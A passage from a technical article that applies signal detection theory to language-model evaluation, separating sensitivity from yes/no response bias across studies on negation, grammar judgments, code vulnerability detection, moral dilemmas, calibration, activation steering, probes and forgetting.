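|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 51.8% | 53.5% | 0.518 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 45.5% | 79.9% | 0.455 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

Gemma 3 12B passes and GPT-5.4-mini fails, although GPT-5.4-mini separates the two kinds of item much better. The minimum also doesn't show which answer a model leans toward. If the minimum drops in a new version, testers need both accuracies to tell whether the version lost skill or only shifted its default guess.

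Reversed questions are also harder because the model has to understand the negation. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was 49% to 58% on four kinds of negated question but 29% on the fifth, "Does it not follow that...?" In a separate comparison, Claude Opus 4.7 got 78% right and answered yes 10% of the time when the question used "incorrect" or "invalid". When the question used "not correct" or "not valid", it got 21% right and answered yes 66% of the time.

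A score of 21% is too far below chance to come from guessing. In everyday English, someone who agrees with a statement may well answer "yes" to "Is it not correct that...?", which the answer key marks as wrong. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity. They excluded the "not correct" and "not valid" questions from the main scores but kept "Does it not follow". On the questions without negation, Opus 4.7 would have a floor of 0.870, compared with 0.570 overall, so much of its apparent weakness comes from negated questions. The general finding holds up better, since only 10 of the 29 models exceed 0.5 on the questions without negation. Models also gave most of these answers without step-by-step reasoning, because the researchers switched it off wherever they could.

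### Making the model choose

In a two-alternative forced-choice test, which makes the model pick the yes item out of a pair, a preference for the word "yes" can't help. The model may still prefer whichever item comes first, so testers should show every pair in both orders. Let H be the share of trials on which the model picks the first item when that is correct, and F the share on which it picks the first item when that is wrong. Then

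d′ = [z(H) − z(F)] / √2

separates skill from the preference for a position. The division by √2 is there because the model has two pieces of evidence to compare instead of one.

Showing both items at once may explain conflicting results on PrimeVul. *TREAT* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4.1 got both versions right in 90.8% of 200 pairs and GPT-5 in 80.3%, whereas the models that Cichoń and Dmitruk tested got 7% to 18%. Gao and colleagues showed the vulnerable and repaired versions together and asked for a label for each, while Cichoń and Dmitruk showed each version separately, so the two percentages come from different tasks despite having the same name. Better models are probably not the reason for the gap, because when Gao and colleagues showed the models one function at a time, GPT-4.1 was right only 59.8% of the time and GPT-5 67.3%. Running the same models on the same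 pairs in both formats would test whether the format explains the gap.

A small calculation shows how large the gap between the formats can be. Suppose that the evidence for "vulnerable" has three parts: one shared by both versions of a function, such as how risky that kind of code looks in general; an extra amount, δ, that only the vulnerable version has; and random noise. If the shared part has standard deviation σ₁ across pairs and the noise has standard deviation σ₂, then

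d′ for single items = δ / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

share of correct choices = Φ(δ / (√2 × σ₂))

The shared part makes single items harder to judge, but it cancels when the model compares the two versions in a matched pair. With δ = 2, σ₁ = 3 and σ₂ = 1, d′ for single items is 0.63 and accuracy on them is at most 62%, but the model picks the right version in a matched pair 92% of the time. The area under the ROC curve for single items is 67%, which equals the share of correct choices the model would make if testers paired items at random.

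Cancelling is probably not the whole explanation for code. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked six open models of up to 14 billion parameters about each version separately and compared the probabilities they gave to "yes". This also cancels the shared part, but the vulnerable version got the higher probability only 45% to 55% of the time. Seeing both versions side by side must help in another way, perhaps by drawing attention to the changed lines. It also lets a model use length as a shortcut, because repairs usually add code. The repaired version was longer in 87.5% of Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, so a program that always called the shorter version vulnerable would do nearly as well as GPT-4.1. Testers can prevent this by using pairs of almost equal length.

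The order of the functions in each pair matters too. GPT-3.5 reversed the labels in 47.9% of Gao and colleagues' pairs and got both right in 13.0%. If the vulnerable function usually came first, a tendency to label the second one vulnerable could produce such figures.

### The dispute over grammar judgments

Linguists have argued about whether forced choice is a fair substitute for a yes/no question. Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023), in *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy, absence of response stability, and a yes-response bias*, asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3 whether sentences were grammatically correct. They asked about each of 80 sentences ten times, and half of the sentences were ungrammatical. The models were right more often than chance on grammatical sentences and less often than chance on ungrammatical ones, and their answers to the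 same sentence varied. The 80 people who took the same test did far better. The researchers concluded that such models should not serve as theories of human language.

The hit rate and the false-alarm rate were both above one half, which shows a bias towards answering yes but doesn't by itself rule out sensitivity.

Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) replied in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. They arranged the material in minimal pairs, sentences that differ only in the feature that makes one of them ungrammatical, and compared the probabilities a model gave to the two sentences. The model doesn't answer a question, so a preference for "yes" can't affect the result. The models had high accuracy on this test, and their probabilities also followed finer differences in how acceptable people found the sentences.

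Dentella, Günther and Leivada objected in *Reply to Hu et al.* (2024) that this applied different standards to people and models. The people had answered a question about one sentence at a time, while the models got credit for a comparison that nobody had asked them to make. Hu and Levy, by contrast, had already argued in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) that a question about grammar also tests whether the model can understand the question and report on its own knowledge, so a wrong answer may come from a failure at either step.

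Later work suggests that the two methods measure different abilities. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, examined 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. Probabilities were informative within a pair, but they separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when the sentences were unpaired. A sentence's probability also depends on its content, so an ungrammatical sentence about an everyday event can be more probable than a grammatical one about something strange. The effect of content is the shared part of the evidence in the calculation above. It cancels within a minimal pair, but it differs between unrelated sentences, so no single probability threshold would work for sentences in general.

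*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Hu and Mahowald, 2025) tested 21 open models with both prompted questions and probability comparisons. Both methods gave high accuracy, so the poor results of 2023 don't apply to prompting in general. But a model's prompted answers predicted its own probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model.

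Hu and colleagues were therefore right that a run of "yes" answers can hide grammatical knowledge, and Dentella and colleagues were right that a choice within a pair can't substitute for a judgment about a single sentence. Similarly, if a new model version does worse on yes/no questions but still chooses correctly within matched pairs, it can still tell the two items in a pair apart. It may nevertheless have become worse at judging one sentence, function or photograph alone, and users often have only one to show it.

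## Why a model leans towards yes or no

The answer options in the prime-number prompt from the GPT-4 dispute were "[Yes]" and "[No]", in that order. The June version nearly always answered no. It may have leaned towards the word "no", towards whichever answer came last in the prompt, or towards rejecting the claim that a number was prime. Each of these leanings lowers both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. The criterion, c, depends only on those two rates, so it can't show which leaning is responsible. A new version can change any of these leanings, or change two in opposite directions and leave c unchanged.

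### Word, position and verdict

Asking a question both ways, as Hasan and colleagues did, shows a leaning but not its source. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Haonan Huang separated the sources with prompts that vary one feature of the question at a time. Huang tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 moral dilemmas, in 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting, over 1.35 million trials. Each dilemma offers two courses of action, one of which does harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good. Moral dilemmas have no answer key, so the study measures leaning and not accuracy.

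Its basic unit is the flip pair, two questions that differ in one feature, such as "Do you approve...?" and "Do you oppose...?" followed by the same action. Let p₊ be the probability that the model endorses the action when this takes a "yes", and p₋ the probability when it takes a "no". Then

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

lean = p₊ − p₋

A model that consistently favours the action answers yes to the first question and no to the second, so its stance is 1 and its lean is 0. A model that answers no to both has a stance of 0 and a lean of −1. The average share of yes answers is (1 + lean)/2.

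The next step varies the order in which the prompt prints the two answers. A preference for a word stays the same when the order changes, while a preference for a position reverses. If L₁ is the lean when "yes" comes first and L₂ the lean when "no" comes first,

word = ½(L₁ + L₂)

position = ½(L₁ − L₂)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest lean in the study. With "yes" printed first, its lean was −0.91, meaning it answered yes about 5% of the time. A preference for the word "no" accounts for −0.70 of this, and a preference for the last position accounts for −0.21. With "no" printed first, the two preferences oppose each other and the lean shrinks to −0.49. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the same swap shrinks the lean from −0.74 to about −0.07. A tester who reordered the answers between two version tests could therefore record a large change in c caused by the reordering alone.

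A model that leans towards "yes" may still prefer either the word itself or affirming what the question proposes. To separate these, Huang had the models answer with letters, such as "A" for yes and "B" for no. Eight prompts covered every combination of two verbs, two assignments of meaning to the letters and two letter orders. Averaging over them cancels the model's stance and any preference for a letter or position, leaving its preference for affirming, which Huang calls verdict attachment.

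| Model, without reasoning | Overall lean | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

GPT-5.6-Luna looks almost unbiased on yes/no questions but has the largest verdict attachment in the study, and the attachment also appeared when numbers or plus and minus signs replaced the letters. This combination is puzzling because a preference for affirming should also produce extra yes answers. Either a tendency to avoid the word "yes" cancels the preference, or the preference is weaker when the model answers in words.

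The result also depends on the wording. Huang reran the test, replacing the "approve" and "oppose" questions with two questions about opposite actions. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.13, statistically indistinguishable from zero, and its word lean moved from −0.03 to −0.29. The original +0.42 may therefore be mostly a reaction to those two verbs. Sonnet 4.5's yes/no results have a different weakness, since they use only the 43% of question sets in which the scoring program could read every reply.

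A model's lean can change a lot between releases. Claude Sonnet 5 without reasoning had an overall lean of +0.07, compared with −0.91 for Sonnet 4.5, so it answered yes about 54% of the time instead of 5%. The parts of a lean can also change while the overall lean barely changes. As GPT-5.6-Luna's reasoning setting went from none to low to high, its overall lean stayed between −0.07 and −0.09, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.32 to 0.22.

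Easy items can hide a leaning. Huang also had the models rate each course of action on numerical scales, which gives a stance, θ, from −1 to 1 without any yes/no question. The paper then fits

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s)

p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, m is how far the wording pushes the model, and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance does. With m = 0.2 and s = 0.1, a model that is exactly undecided has a lean of 0.76. On a dilemma where its stance is 0.8, the same model has a lean of less than 0.01, because it gives the same verdict whichever way the question pushes it.

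Gemini 3 Flash had small leans overall, but only three of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis were close calls for it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had a near-zero word lean even though 17 of the 18 were close calls, which is much better evidence that the answer word has little effect on it. If a new version leans less than the old one on the same items, it may only have become more confident in its answers, and the lean could return on items that are closer calls.

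### Which way models lean

People tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts. Psychologists call this acquiescence, and it shifts answers by around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) tested five models for the same tendency, using 37,975 variants of questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. In a neutral version, the model chose between two named options, such as "Valid" and "Void". In other versions, it said whether a clause was valid, or whether it agreed or disagreed that the clause was valid.

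Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards the word "no", whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing, but finds no clear pattern in German or Polish. When the English questions changed from neutral to yes/no form, the number of answers equivalent to the second option rose by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model.

The evidence from the "disagree" questions is weaker than it looks. Saying no to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" amounts to choosing the first option, "Valid", but the paper compares the number of these answers with how often the models had chosen the second. Matching each answer with the option it stands for gives a different picture:

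| Model | First option, neutral question | First option, "Do you agree" (yes) | First option, "Do you disagree" (no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86% | 67% | 41% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 80% | 42% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 88% | 75% | 47% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | 38% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 42% | 43% |

A preference for the word "no" would lower the share in the "agree" column and raise it in the "disagree" column. But both shares are lower than the neutral share for every model. If the last two columns are treated as flip pairs, four models lean towards "yes" by 0.20 to 0.30, and GPT-4o shows almost no lean. The models seem to have become more likely to reject the statement, whether that meant answering "yes" or "no". Part of the difference could come from the neutral question, which always named the first option first.

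Whether such a shift raises accuracy depends on the errors a model was already making. On one task about confidentiality clauses, 48% of Mistral's neutral answers were false positives, so rejecting more statements raised its accuracy. On non-compete clauses, only 2% of Llama-3.3-70B's neutral answers were false positives, and its accuracy fell when it rejected more statements.

A flip pair counts a general readiness to reject statements as the model's stance, so detecting that readiness requires a comparison with another kind of answer. Lu, Zhang and Wang (2025), in *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models*, had five models play survey respondents and judge 210 statements, such as "Abortion should be a legal option". When the models rated their support from 0 to 10, 74.5% of the answers were in favour, compared with 60.7% when they answered yes or no. The share was also below 74.5% when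 they answered with 1 or 0 (65.7% with 1 for support and 0 for opposition, and 58.7% with the digits reversed), so the lean against the statements doesn't depend on the word "no".

Lu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 213 news headlines, this time using the letters K and L as neutral labels and swapping their meanings in half the trials. The models judged 39.9% of headlines positive with ratings and 24.6% with letters. The share was 23.2% when a positive judgment meant answering yes to "Is this headline positive?" and 59.3% when it meant answering no to "Is this headline negative?", so here the models did favour the word "no". But the two yes/no questions average 41%, about the same as with ratings, which suggests that the lean towards negative judgments arose with the letter labels. By contrast, people in a household survey in Honduras were 13% more likely to say yes to a yes/no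 question than on a scale.

Models lean in different directions and by different amounts, so no standard correction works for all of them. Early LLaVA models said yes to nearly every question about what a photograph contained, while the open models that Bhatt and Ivanova tested leaned moderately towards no. Testers have to measure the lean for each version on the test and prompt they are using.

### Correcting for a lean

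Testers can estimate a model's lean by recording how it answers when there is nothing to judge. Zhao and colleagues, who found that GPT-3 favoured the most common answer among its examples, replaced the question with "N/A" or a blank and recorded the probability of each answer. They then divided the model's probabilities on real questions by these, a method called contextual calibration. For example, if a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.20 on the blank question and 0.30 on a real one, the ratio is 1.5 for "yes" and 0.70/0.80 = 0.875 for "no", so the corrected answer is "yes". Batch calibration replaces the blank with the average over a batch of real questions and needs no answer key.

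RBCorr, Bhatt and Ivanova's method, averages each answer's log probability over held-out questions, half with the answer yes and half with the answer no, and subtracts that average, whereas contextual calibration divides probabilities. All three methods move only the threshold. With a balanced held-out set, the threshold falls halfway between the average evidence from yes items and the average from no items, which is where c = 0 in the equal-variance model. Correcting the later version in the worked example would raise its accuracy on a balanced test from 68% to 77%, the same as the earlier version's.

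Batch calibration depends on the balance of the held-out set. If testers applied it to only the 500 primes, the average would fall in the middle of the yes curve, and the corrected model would call roughly half of the primes composite, however skilled it was.

Bhatt and Ivanova report results for Llama-3.1-8B before and after instruction tuning, which resemble a version comparison. Their four yes/no question sets give these accuracies:

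| Question set | Base model | Instruction-tuned | Base model, corrected | Instruction-tuned, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 74.2% | 78.8% | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| Reading comprehension | 59.0% | 86.6% | 87.9% | 88.7% |
| Properties of things | 79.0% | 86.3% | 87.0% | 86.3% |
| Everyday situations | 65.9% | 75.0% | 72.5% | 75.5% |

Before correction, the instruction-tuned model is ahead on every set, by almost 28 points on reading comprehension. After correction, it leads by at most 3 points and the base model is slightly ahead on two sets, so most of the apparent advantage came from a better-placed threshold.

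If the correction removes a drop between versions, the newer version's probabilities still separate yes items from no items about as well as before, and the drop came from a lean towards yes or no. Users who receive uncorrected answers still get worse results. If the drop remains, the newer version may have lost sensitivity, or its lean may differ between kinds of item. For example, GPT-4 without step-by-step reasoning mostly answered no to questions about primes and yes to questions about senators, so a single correction for both lists could not have fixed its answers.

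Each version needs its own bias correction. When Bhatt and Ivanova applied one model's correction to another model of the same family, only 10% of the transfers kept at least 80% of the benefit, and on average the bias got worse. Transfers between prompts succeeded just as rarely. A tester who reused the old version's correction on the new one could measure a drop in capability that hadn't happened.

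How the bias is estimated matters too. On the reading questions, contextual calibration raised the base model's accuracy by 12 points, less than half as much as RBCorr did. On four-option multiple-choice questions, contextual calibration lowered its accuracy by 10 to 14 points, while RBCorr changed it by less than one point. All of these methods need the model's probabilities, or a less precise estimate of them from repeated sampling.

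### Changed evidence or a changed threshold

A correction works equally well whether the new version needs more evidence to answer "yes" or finds less evidence in every item. Both changes produce the same c, and psychologists have long argued about what this means for their experiments. *Signal detection measures cannot distinguish perceptual biases from response biases* (Witt, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) objects to the common practice of treating a change in c as proof that people changed how they decide rather than what they perceived.

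Their example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a line looks longer when the tails at its ends point outwards and shorter when they point inwards. They simulated observers who saw lines of 5 cm and 7 cm and called a line "long" if it looked longer than 6 cm. The tails affected only how long the lines looked, but this changed c and not d′.

If outward tails add 0.8 cm to every line's apparent length, an observer with the simulation's level of noise will call 93% of the long lines and 43% of the short ones "long". An observer who sees the lengths correctly but calls everything above 5.2 cm "long" will produce the same rates, so the rates can't distinguish the two observers. Witt and colleagues make an exception for experiments in which trials with a correct answer of "no" contain no signal at all, because an illusion can then change what the observer perceives only on the "yes" trials.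 Few tests of language models meet this condition. In a test of whether numbers are prime, for example, a composite number gives the model as much to judge as a prime does.

The objection limits what testers can conclude about why c shifted, but not about skill. A version of GPT-4 might register less evidence for "prime" in every number, or it might have a higher threshold for answering "prime". In either case, it would separate primes from composites as well as before.

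Testers who want to know why a model leans towards one answer need a second measure that doesn't involve choosing between two answers. Sánchez-Fuenzalida, van Gaal and colleagues (2023), in *Predictions and rewards affect decision-making but not subjective experience*, asked people either to judge whether a line was longer than a reference line or to reproduce its length. Participants learned which task to do only after the line had disappeared. The researchers biased the judgments in three ways: with the Müller-Lyer illusion, by showing one kind of line more often, and by penalising one kind of error more heavily. All three shifted c, but only the illusion changed the lengths that people reproduced. The other two apparently changed the response rule but not perception.

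However, the second measure can pick up bias from the first. *The act of detecting a stimulus contaminates measures of conscious experience* (Sánchez-Fuenzalida, Jungerius and colleagues, 2026) reports similar experiments with 505 people and very faint patterns. When the experiments mixed yes/no trials, which asked whether a pattern was present, with the reproduction trials, penalties and frequent patterns also made people less likely to reproduce a blank. This effect disappeared without the yes/no trials.

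Another approach keeps the two-way choice but switches which answer goes with which percept. *Decoupling sensory from decisional choice biases in perceptual decision making* (Linares, Aguilar-Lleyda and López-Moliner, 2019) used this approach with human observers. Observers who prefer one answer favour it under both sets of instructions, but if their perception is distorted, the answer they favour changes with the instructions. The flip pair applies the same logic to language models.

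For a language model, the closest equivalent to reproducing a line is giving a numerical rating. Testers should ask for the rating in a separate conversation, as Huang did for the dilemmas, so that an earlier yes or no can't influence it. Ratings also lean, but in that study the leans were fairly small. On the scale from −1 to 1, a model's stance typically varied by 0.14 between equivalent wordings, whereas the yes/no leans reached 0.91.

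Models can also state their decision in their own words. Huang tried this with 21 of the configurations and had two other models classify the replies. Both classifiers found a clear decision in 97.5% of the replies, and they agreed on the decision in every one of those replies. The median correlation between the decisions and the ratings was 0.87.

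## What retraining changes: the threshold, the use of evidence or the knowledge

On a test of when to use a tool, Qwen3-32B answered 69% of the questions correctly, and Qwen3.5-27B, a slightly smaller model from the next generation, answered 62%. The newer model answered yes to 34% of the items where yes was correct, compared with 69% for the older one, and to 10% of the items where no was correct, compared with 31%. The two models have nearly the same d′, so most of the drop in accuracy comes from the newer model's higher criterion.

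If d′ had fallen as well, the answers alone could not have shown why. The newer model might have lost the information it needed, or it might still have had the information and used it badly. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for the information in its internal states, which makes it possible to tell three kinds of change apart:

| What the update changed | d′ of the answers | Information in the internal states |
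|---|---|---|
| The threshold | stays the same | stays the same |
| The use of evidence | falls or rises | stays the same |
| The knowledge | falls | shrinks |

The criterion can move in all three cases, so a shift in c does not rule out the other changes.

### Same size, different threshold

The Qwen figures come from FLIPACT, the set of questions about humidifiers and other tools in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. Its basic unit is a quad, four questions that combine two tools with two states of the world:

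| | Humidifier (adds 2 steps of moisture) | Industrial dehumidifier (removes 3) |
|---|---|---|
| **Very dry room** (2 steps too dry) | Yes, +2 | No, −3 |
| **Dangerously wet room** (3 steps too wet) | No, −2 | Yes, +3 |

The numbers next to the answers are evidence scores. If v is the room's distance from its normal state and m is the change the tool makes, then

evidence = |v| − |v + m|

and the correct answer is yes when the result is positive. A humidifier in the very dry room scores |−2| − |−2 + 2| = 2. All four questions need the same knowledge of what the tools do and what the rooms need. A model that knows what a humidifier is for but ignores the state of the room gives the same answer in both rows and gets one of them wrong.

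An S-shaped curve, σ, relates each model's answers to these scores:

share of yes answers = σ(a × (evidence − τ))

The slope a is the model's sensitivity and τ is its criterion. A positive τ means the model answers yes less often than the evidence warrants. In practice, τ behaves like c divided by d′, so a new version with higher sensitivity can have a τ closer to zero even if its c hasn't changed.

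The paper tested 44 open models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on 1,880 questions, half of which had yes as the correct answer. As a capability should, sensitivity usually rose with size within a model family, and it correlated with d′ on three of four other tests of when to act. The criterion showed no such relation to size when the researchers pooled the families. Of the 21 models whose τ they could estimate well with reasoning switched off, 18 were too reluctant to say yes.

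Two releases of Mistral-Small-24B, from January and June 2025, are the same size but fall on opposite sides of zero. The table shows them with the two Qwen models. The hit and false-alarm rates, d′ and c follow from the published accuracies:

| Model | τ | Accuracy | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B, January | +2.18 | 61% | 44% | 22% | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, June | −1.10 | 64% | 76% | 48% | 0.8 | −0.3 |
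| Qwen3-32B | +0.14 | 69% | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.68 | 62% | 34% | 10% | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The two Mistral releases have almost the same accuracy, but the June release approved far more of the helpful actions and more than twice as many of the other actions. The small rise in d′ could be due to chance.

The Mistral shift also appeared on When2Call, where models choose among four replies instead of saying yes or no. Mistral's c fell from −0.04 to −0.33. The two Qwen models had almost the same c there (0.01 and 0.06), which makes sense because Qwen3.5-27B's reluctance on FLIPACT was mostly a preference for the word "no".

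### Moving the threshold on purpose

Comparing releases can't show which part of the training moved the criterion, so the researchers moved it themselves. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word. The researchers took the activations from a layer about 60% of the way through the network and fitted a formula that uses them to predict the model's own yes-or-no answer. The formula's coefficients define a direction. They then added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the model answered, a method called steering. This makes the model more likely to act without changing its weights.

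Steering made the January Mistral release call a tool on 55% of 600 When2Call questions, up from 37%, and lowered the criterion c from 0.39 to −0.13. Accuracy fell by three points because many of the extra calls were unwarranted. Of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting when steered, but only four of those also passed all the checks against random and unrelated directions.

The next experiment put the shift into the weights. Each of four models trained on 940 FLIPACT questions to reproduce the answer probabilities of its own steered copy, a process called distillation. It never saw the correct answers. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model on the correct answers. The table gives a, τ and accuracy on questions that the models had not trained on:

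| Model | Before | After distillation | After training on correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47, +2.33, 60% | 0.55, −2.11, 64% | 1.09, −0.02, 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75, +1.88, 65% | 0.73, +0.86, 70% | 1.22, +0.18, 83% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.36, +2.17, 59% | 0.35, +0.30, 61% | 1.56, −0.41, 83% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59, +3.47, 59% | 0.42, +0.19, 62% | 1.16, +0.08, 79% |

Distillation lowered τ in every model without significantly changing sensitivity, which does not by itself show that sensitivity stayed the same. The results rule out a slope change of more than 0.12 for Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma, but not for the other two models. Distilling from a copy steered in a random direction moved τ at most a fifth as far.

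Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity by 0.5 to 1.2 and brought τ close to zero. A tester who saw only the change in τ could not have told which kind of training a model had received.

The distilled shift also carried over to six other benchmarks. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could score, and AUC stayed within 0.02 of its earlier value on the five benchmarks where they could compute it. Balanced accuracy rose by up to six points where a model had been too reluctant to act. Where a model had been too ready to act, it mostly fell by up to four points, and in one case by about ten. The gain in sensitivity from correct answers did not reliably carry over, so what the models learned may have been specific to these questions about tools.

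Yes/no answers alone can make a threshold change look like a gain in skill. On QuestBench, which asks whether a problem contains enough information to solve, distillation raised Qwen3-8B's d′ by 0.72, normally a large gain, but its AUC fell by 0.012. The ROC curve had a slope of 1.42 instead of the 1 that d′ assumes, so d′ rose even though the model had only moved to another point on the same curve.

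### Evidence that the answers don't use

Laubrock asked models whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and also tested whether the models' activations contained information about authorship. He used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict the correct answer from a model's activations. If a probe can tell human from AI texts that it was not trained on, the activations contain that information, regardless of what the model answers.

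He compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their post-trained versions, using the same plain prompt for both. The table gives the median d′ of the probes and the average d′ of the answers:

| Texts | Probes | Answers, base models | Answers, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat messages | 1.35 | −0.27 | −0.47 |
| Newspaper segments | 2.66 | 0.11 | −0.29 |
| Textbook summaries | 3.70 | 0.42 | 0.01 |

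Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the answers by 0.34 on average, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.56. Average sensitivity fell in all six model families, and sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 combinations of family and text collection. Across three prompt wordings, the average fall was 0.29, but sensitivity fell with every wording in only 8 of the 18 combinations. These results therefore support an average fall but are weak evidence about any single model.

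Some developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training. In most of these models, the drop came during supervised fine-tuning, when a model learns to imitate example conversations. Later stages added little to the drop.

A bias towards answering "human" can't explain the values below zero, because it doesn't change how the models rank the texts. The models must have been responding to misleading properties of the texts.

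Most post-trained models treated long words, nouns and hard-to-read text as signs of AI authorship in the chat messages. But the AI messages in this collection were written to sound like a private group chat, and had fewer of these features than the students' messages. The signs of AI authorship differed between collections. A probe trained on the newspaper segments tended to rate the students' chat messages as more AI-like than the AI messages, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the Gemma models. A model that always relies on the same signs can therefore score above chance on one collection and below chance on another.

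Post-training also changed how models used a stated base rate. When Laubrock raised the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%, the criterion moved by 1.19 on average and d′ by only 0.14. An ideal observer would respond by adding ln 16 = 2.77 to the log-odds of "AI" for every text. The base models added too little (0.18 to 1.40), while five of the six post-trained models added too much (3.67 to 10.93). If a prompt mentions how common yes items are, two versions may therefore respond to that information very differently, and the comparison will partly measure this difference.

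### The opposite change on negated statements

Post-training can also repair the use of evidence. Laubrock asked the same model families whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. A probe separated true from false statements perfectly in every base model, which gives a d′ of 4.54, the highest value the test allows. But the OLMo 2 and Apertus base models answered "false" almost every time, and their answers had a d′ of only 0.80 and −0.88, respectively.

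After supervised fine-tuning, the answers' d′ was 3.36 for OLMo 2 and 4.54 for Apertus, while the probes stayed at the maximum. The probes suggest that the models were already combining the fact with the "not" before fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning taught them to use the result. A tester who had only the answers might have concluded that the models had learned to handle negation.

Post-training had less to correct on statements about assorted facts without negation. The OLMo 2 base model's answers had a d′ of 1.79 and the probe 2.15, and post-training barely changed either. In OLMo 3, d′ fell from 1.61 to 1.34 for the answers and from 1.89 to 1.64 for the probe. Both would be expected to fall if the model had lost some of the information itself, although Laubrock probed only one position in the prompt.

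To find out whether training data can set the direction of such changes, he fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations and added about 2,000 judgments of whether news articles came from a human or an AI. Some models received correct labels and others random ones. The d′ of their answers came out as follows:

| Added judgments | New news articles | Newspaper segments | Textbook summaries | Chat messages |
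|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.30 | −0.06 | −0.12 | 0.04 |
| Random labels | 0.13 | −0.06 | 0.03 | −0.21 |
| Correct labels | 4.28 | 2.18 | 1.39 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels made the model almost perfect on news and much better on two other collections, but worse than chance on chat messages. The retrained model still contained the information about the chats, since a probe reached 1.32 on them, compared with 1.42 in the base model. The model's answers about individual chats had a correlation of 0.68 with the scores of a probe trained on news. It had learned the signs that identify AI-written news and applied them to chats, where they were misleading.

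The same update would look like a large gain or a loss depending on which texts a tester chose. The experiment doesn't explain why ordinary post-training lowered sensitivity, because fine-tuning without the added judgments did not reproduce the drop in the official OLMo 2 release.

### What probes leave open

A probe shows that someone with labelled examples can extract the information, but not that the model uses it or could use it. In Laubrock's study, a classifier that counted words in the chat messages, without using a language model, reached a d′ of 1.73, higher than most of the probes. The probes may therefore have found only features of the wording that any record of the text would preserve.

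Probes can also miss damage. On the textbook summaries, most probes reading activations at the words of the text reached the highest d′ the test allowed, so they would not have shown a small loss. In four of the six model families, probes at the end of the prompt, where the model forms its answer, did worse on at least one collection after post-training. The largest fall in d′ was 0.90, for Gemma 3 4B on the textbook summaries. Post-training may therefore leave information recoverable at the words of the text but make it harder to recover at the end of the prompt.

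Laubrock therefore also swapped activations between versions to test what the answers depend on. In the middle of the network, replacing the fine-tuned Apertus model's activations for the words of a textbook summary with the base model's hardly changed its judgments. Replacing its activations for the words after the summary, including the question, raised its d′ from −0.04 to 0.41, close to the base model's 0.43. At this depth, fine-tuning had mainly changed how the model used the text.

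The division was less clear-cut in lower layers. In Apertus, the text's activations accounted for part of the difference. In OLMo 2, the statement's activations accounted for up to 82% of the repair for negated statements. Fine-tuning had changed both how OLMo 2 represented the statement and how it used that representation, even though probes decoded the truth perfectly before and after. Equal probe accuracy on two versions therefore doesn't prove that their internal states are the same.

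### Knowledge that is hidden and knowledge that is gone

Researchers who train models in stages have long worried about catastrophic forgetting, in which new training destroys what a network learned before. Some of this apparent forgetting is reversible. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 training steps on a new one. When the researchers tried to restore the old task, accuracy rose far above 10%, although it should have been close to zero if the model had lost the knowledge. The paper calls such reversible drops spurious forgetting.

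A more detailed experiment separates the reversible part from the lasting part. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, trained a small model on biographies of invented people until it could recall every fact about them. The people were divided into two groups, A and B, with different sets of possible answers, such as different home cities. The researchers then trained the model only on new people whose answers came from group B's set. Recall of the facts about group A collapsed, partly recovered as this training continued, and then slowly declined again.

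The collapse came from a shift that all the old facts shared. Because every new answer came from group B's set, training pushed the model's internal states in a common direction that favoured those answers. When the researchers subtracted this shared shift from the model's output scores, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. The shared shift resembles a change of criterion because it raises the same answers for every question and leaves the differences between facts intact. The slow decline is a real loss that differs for each fact.

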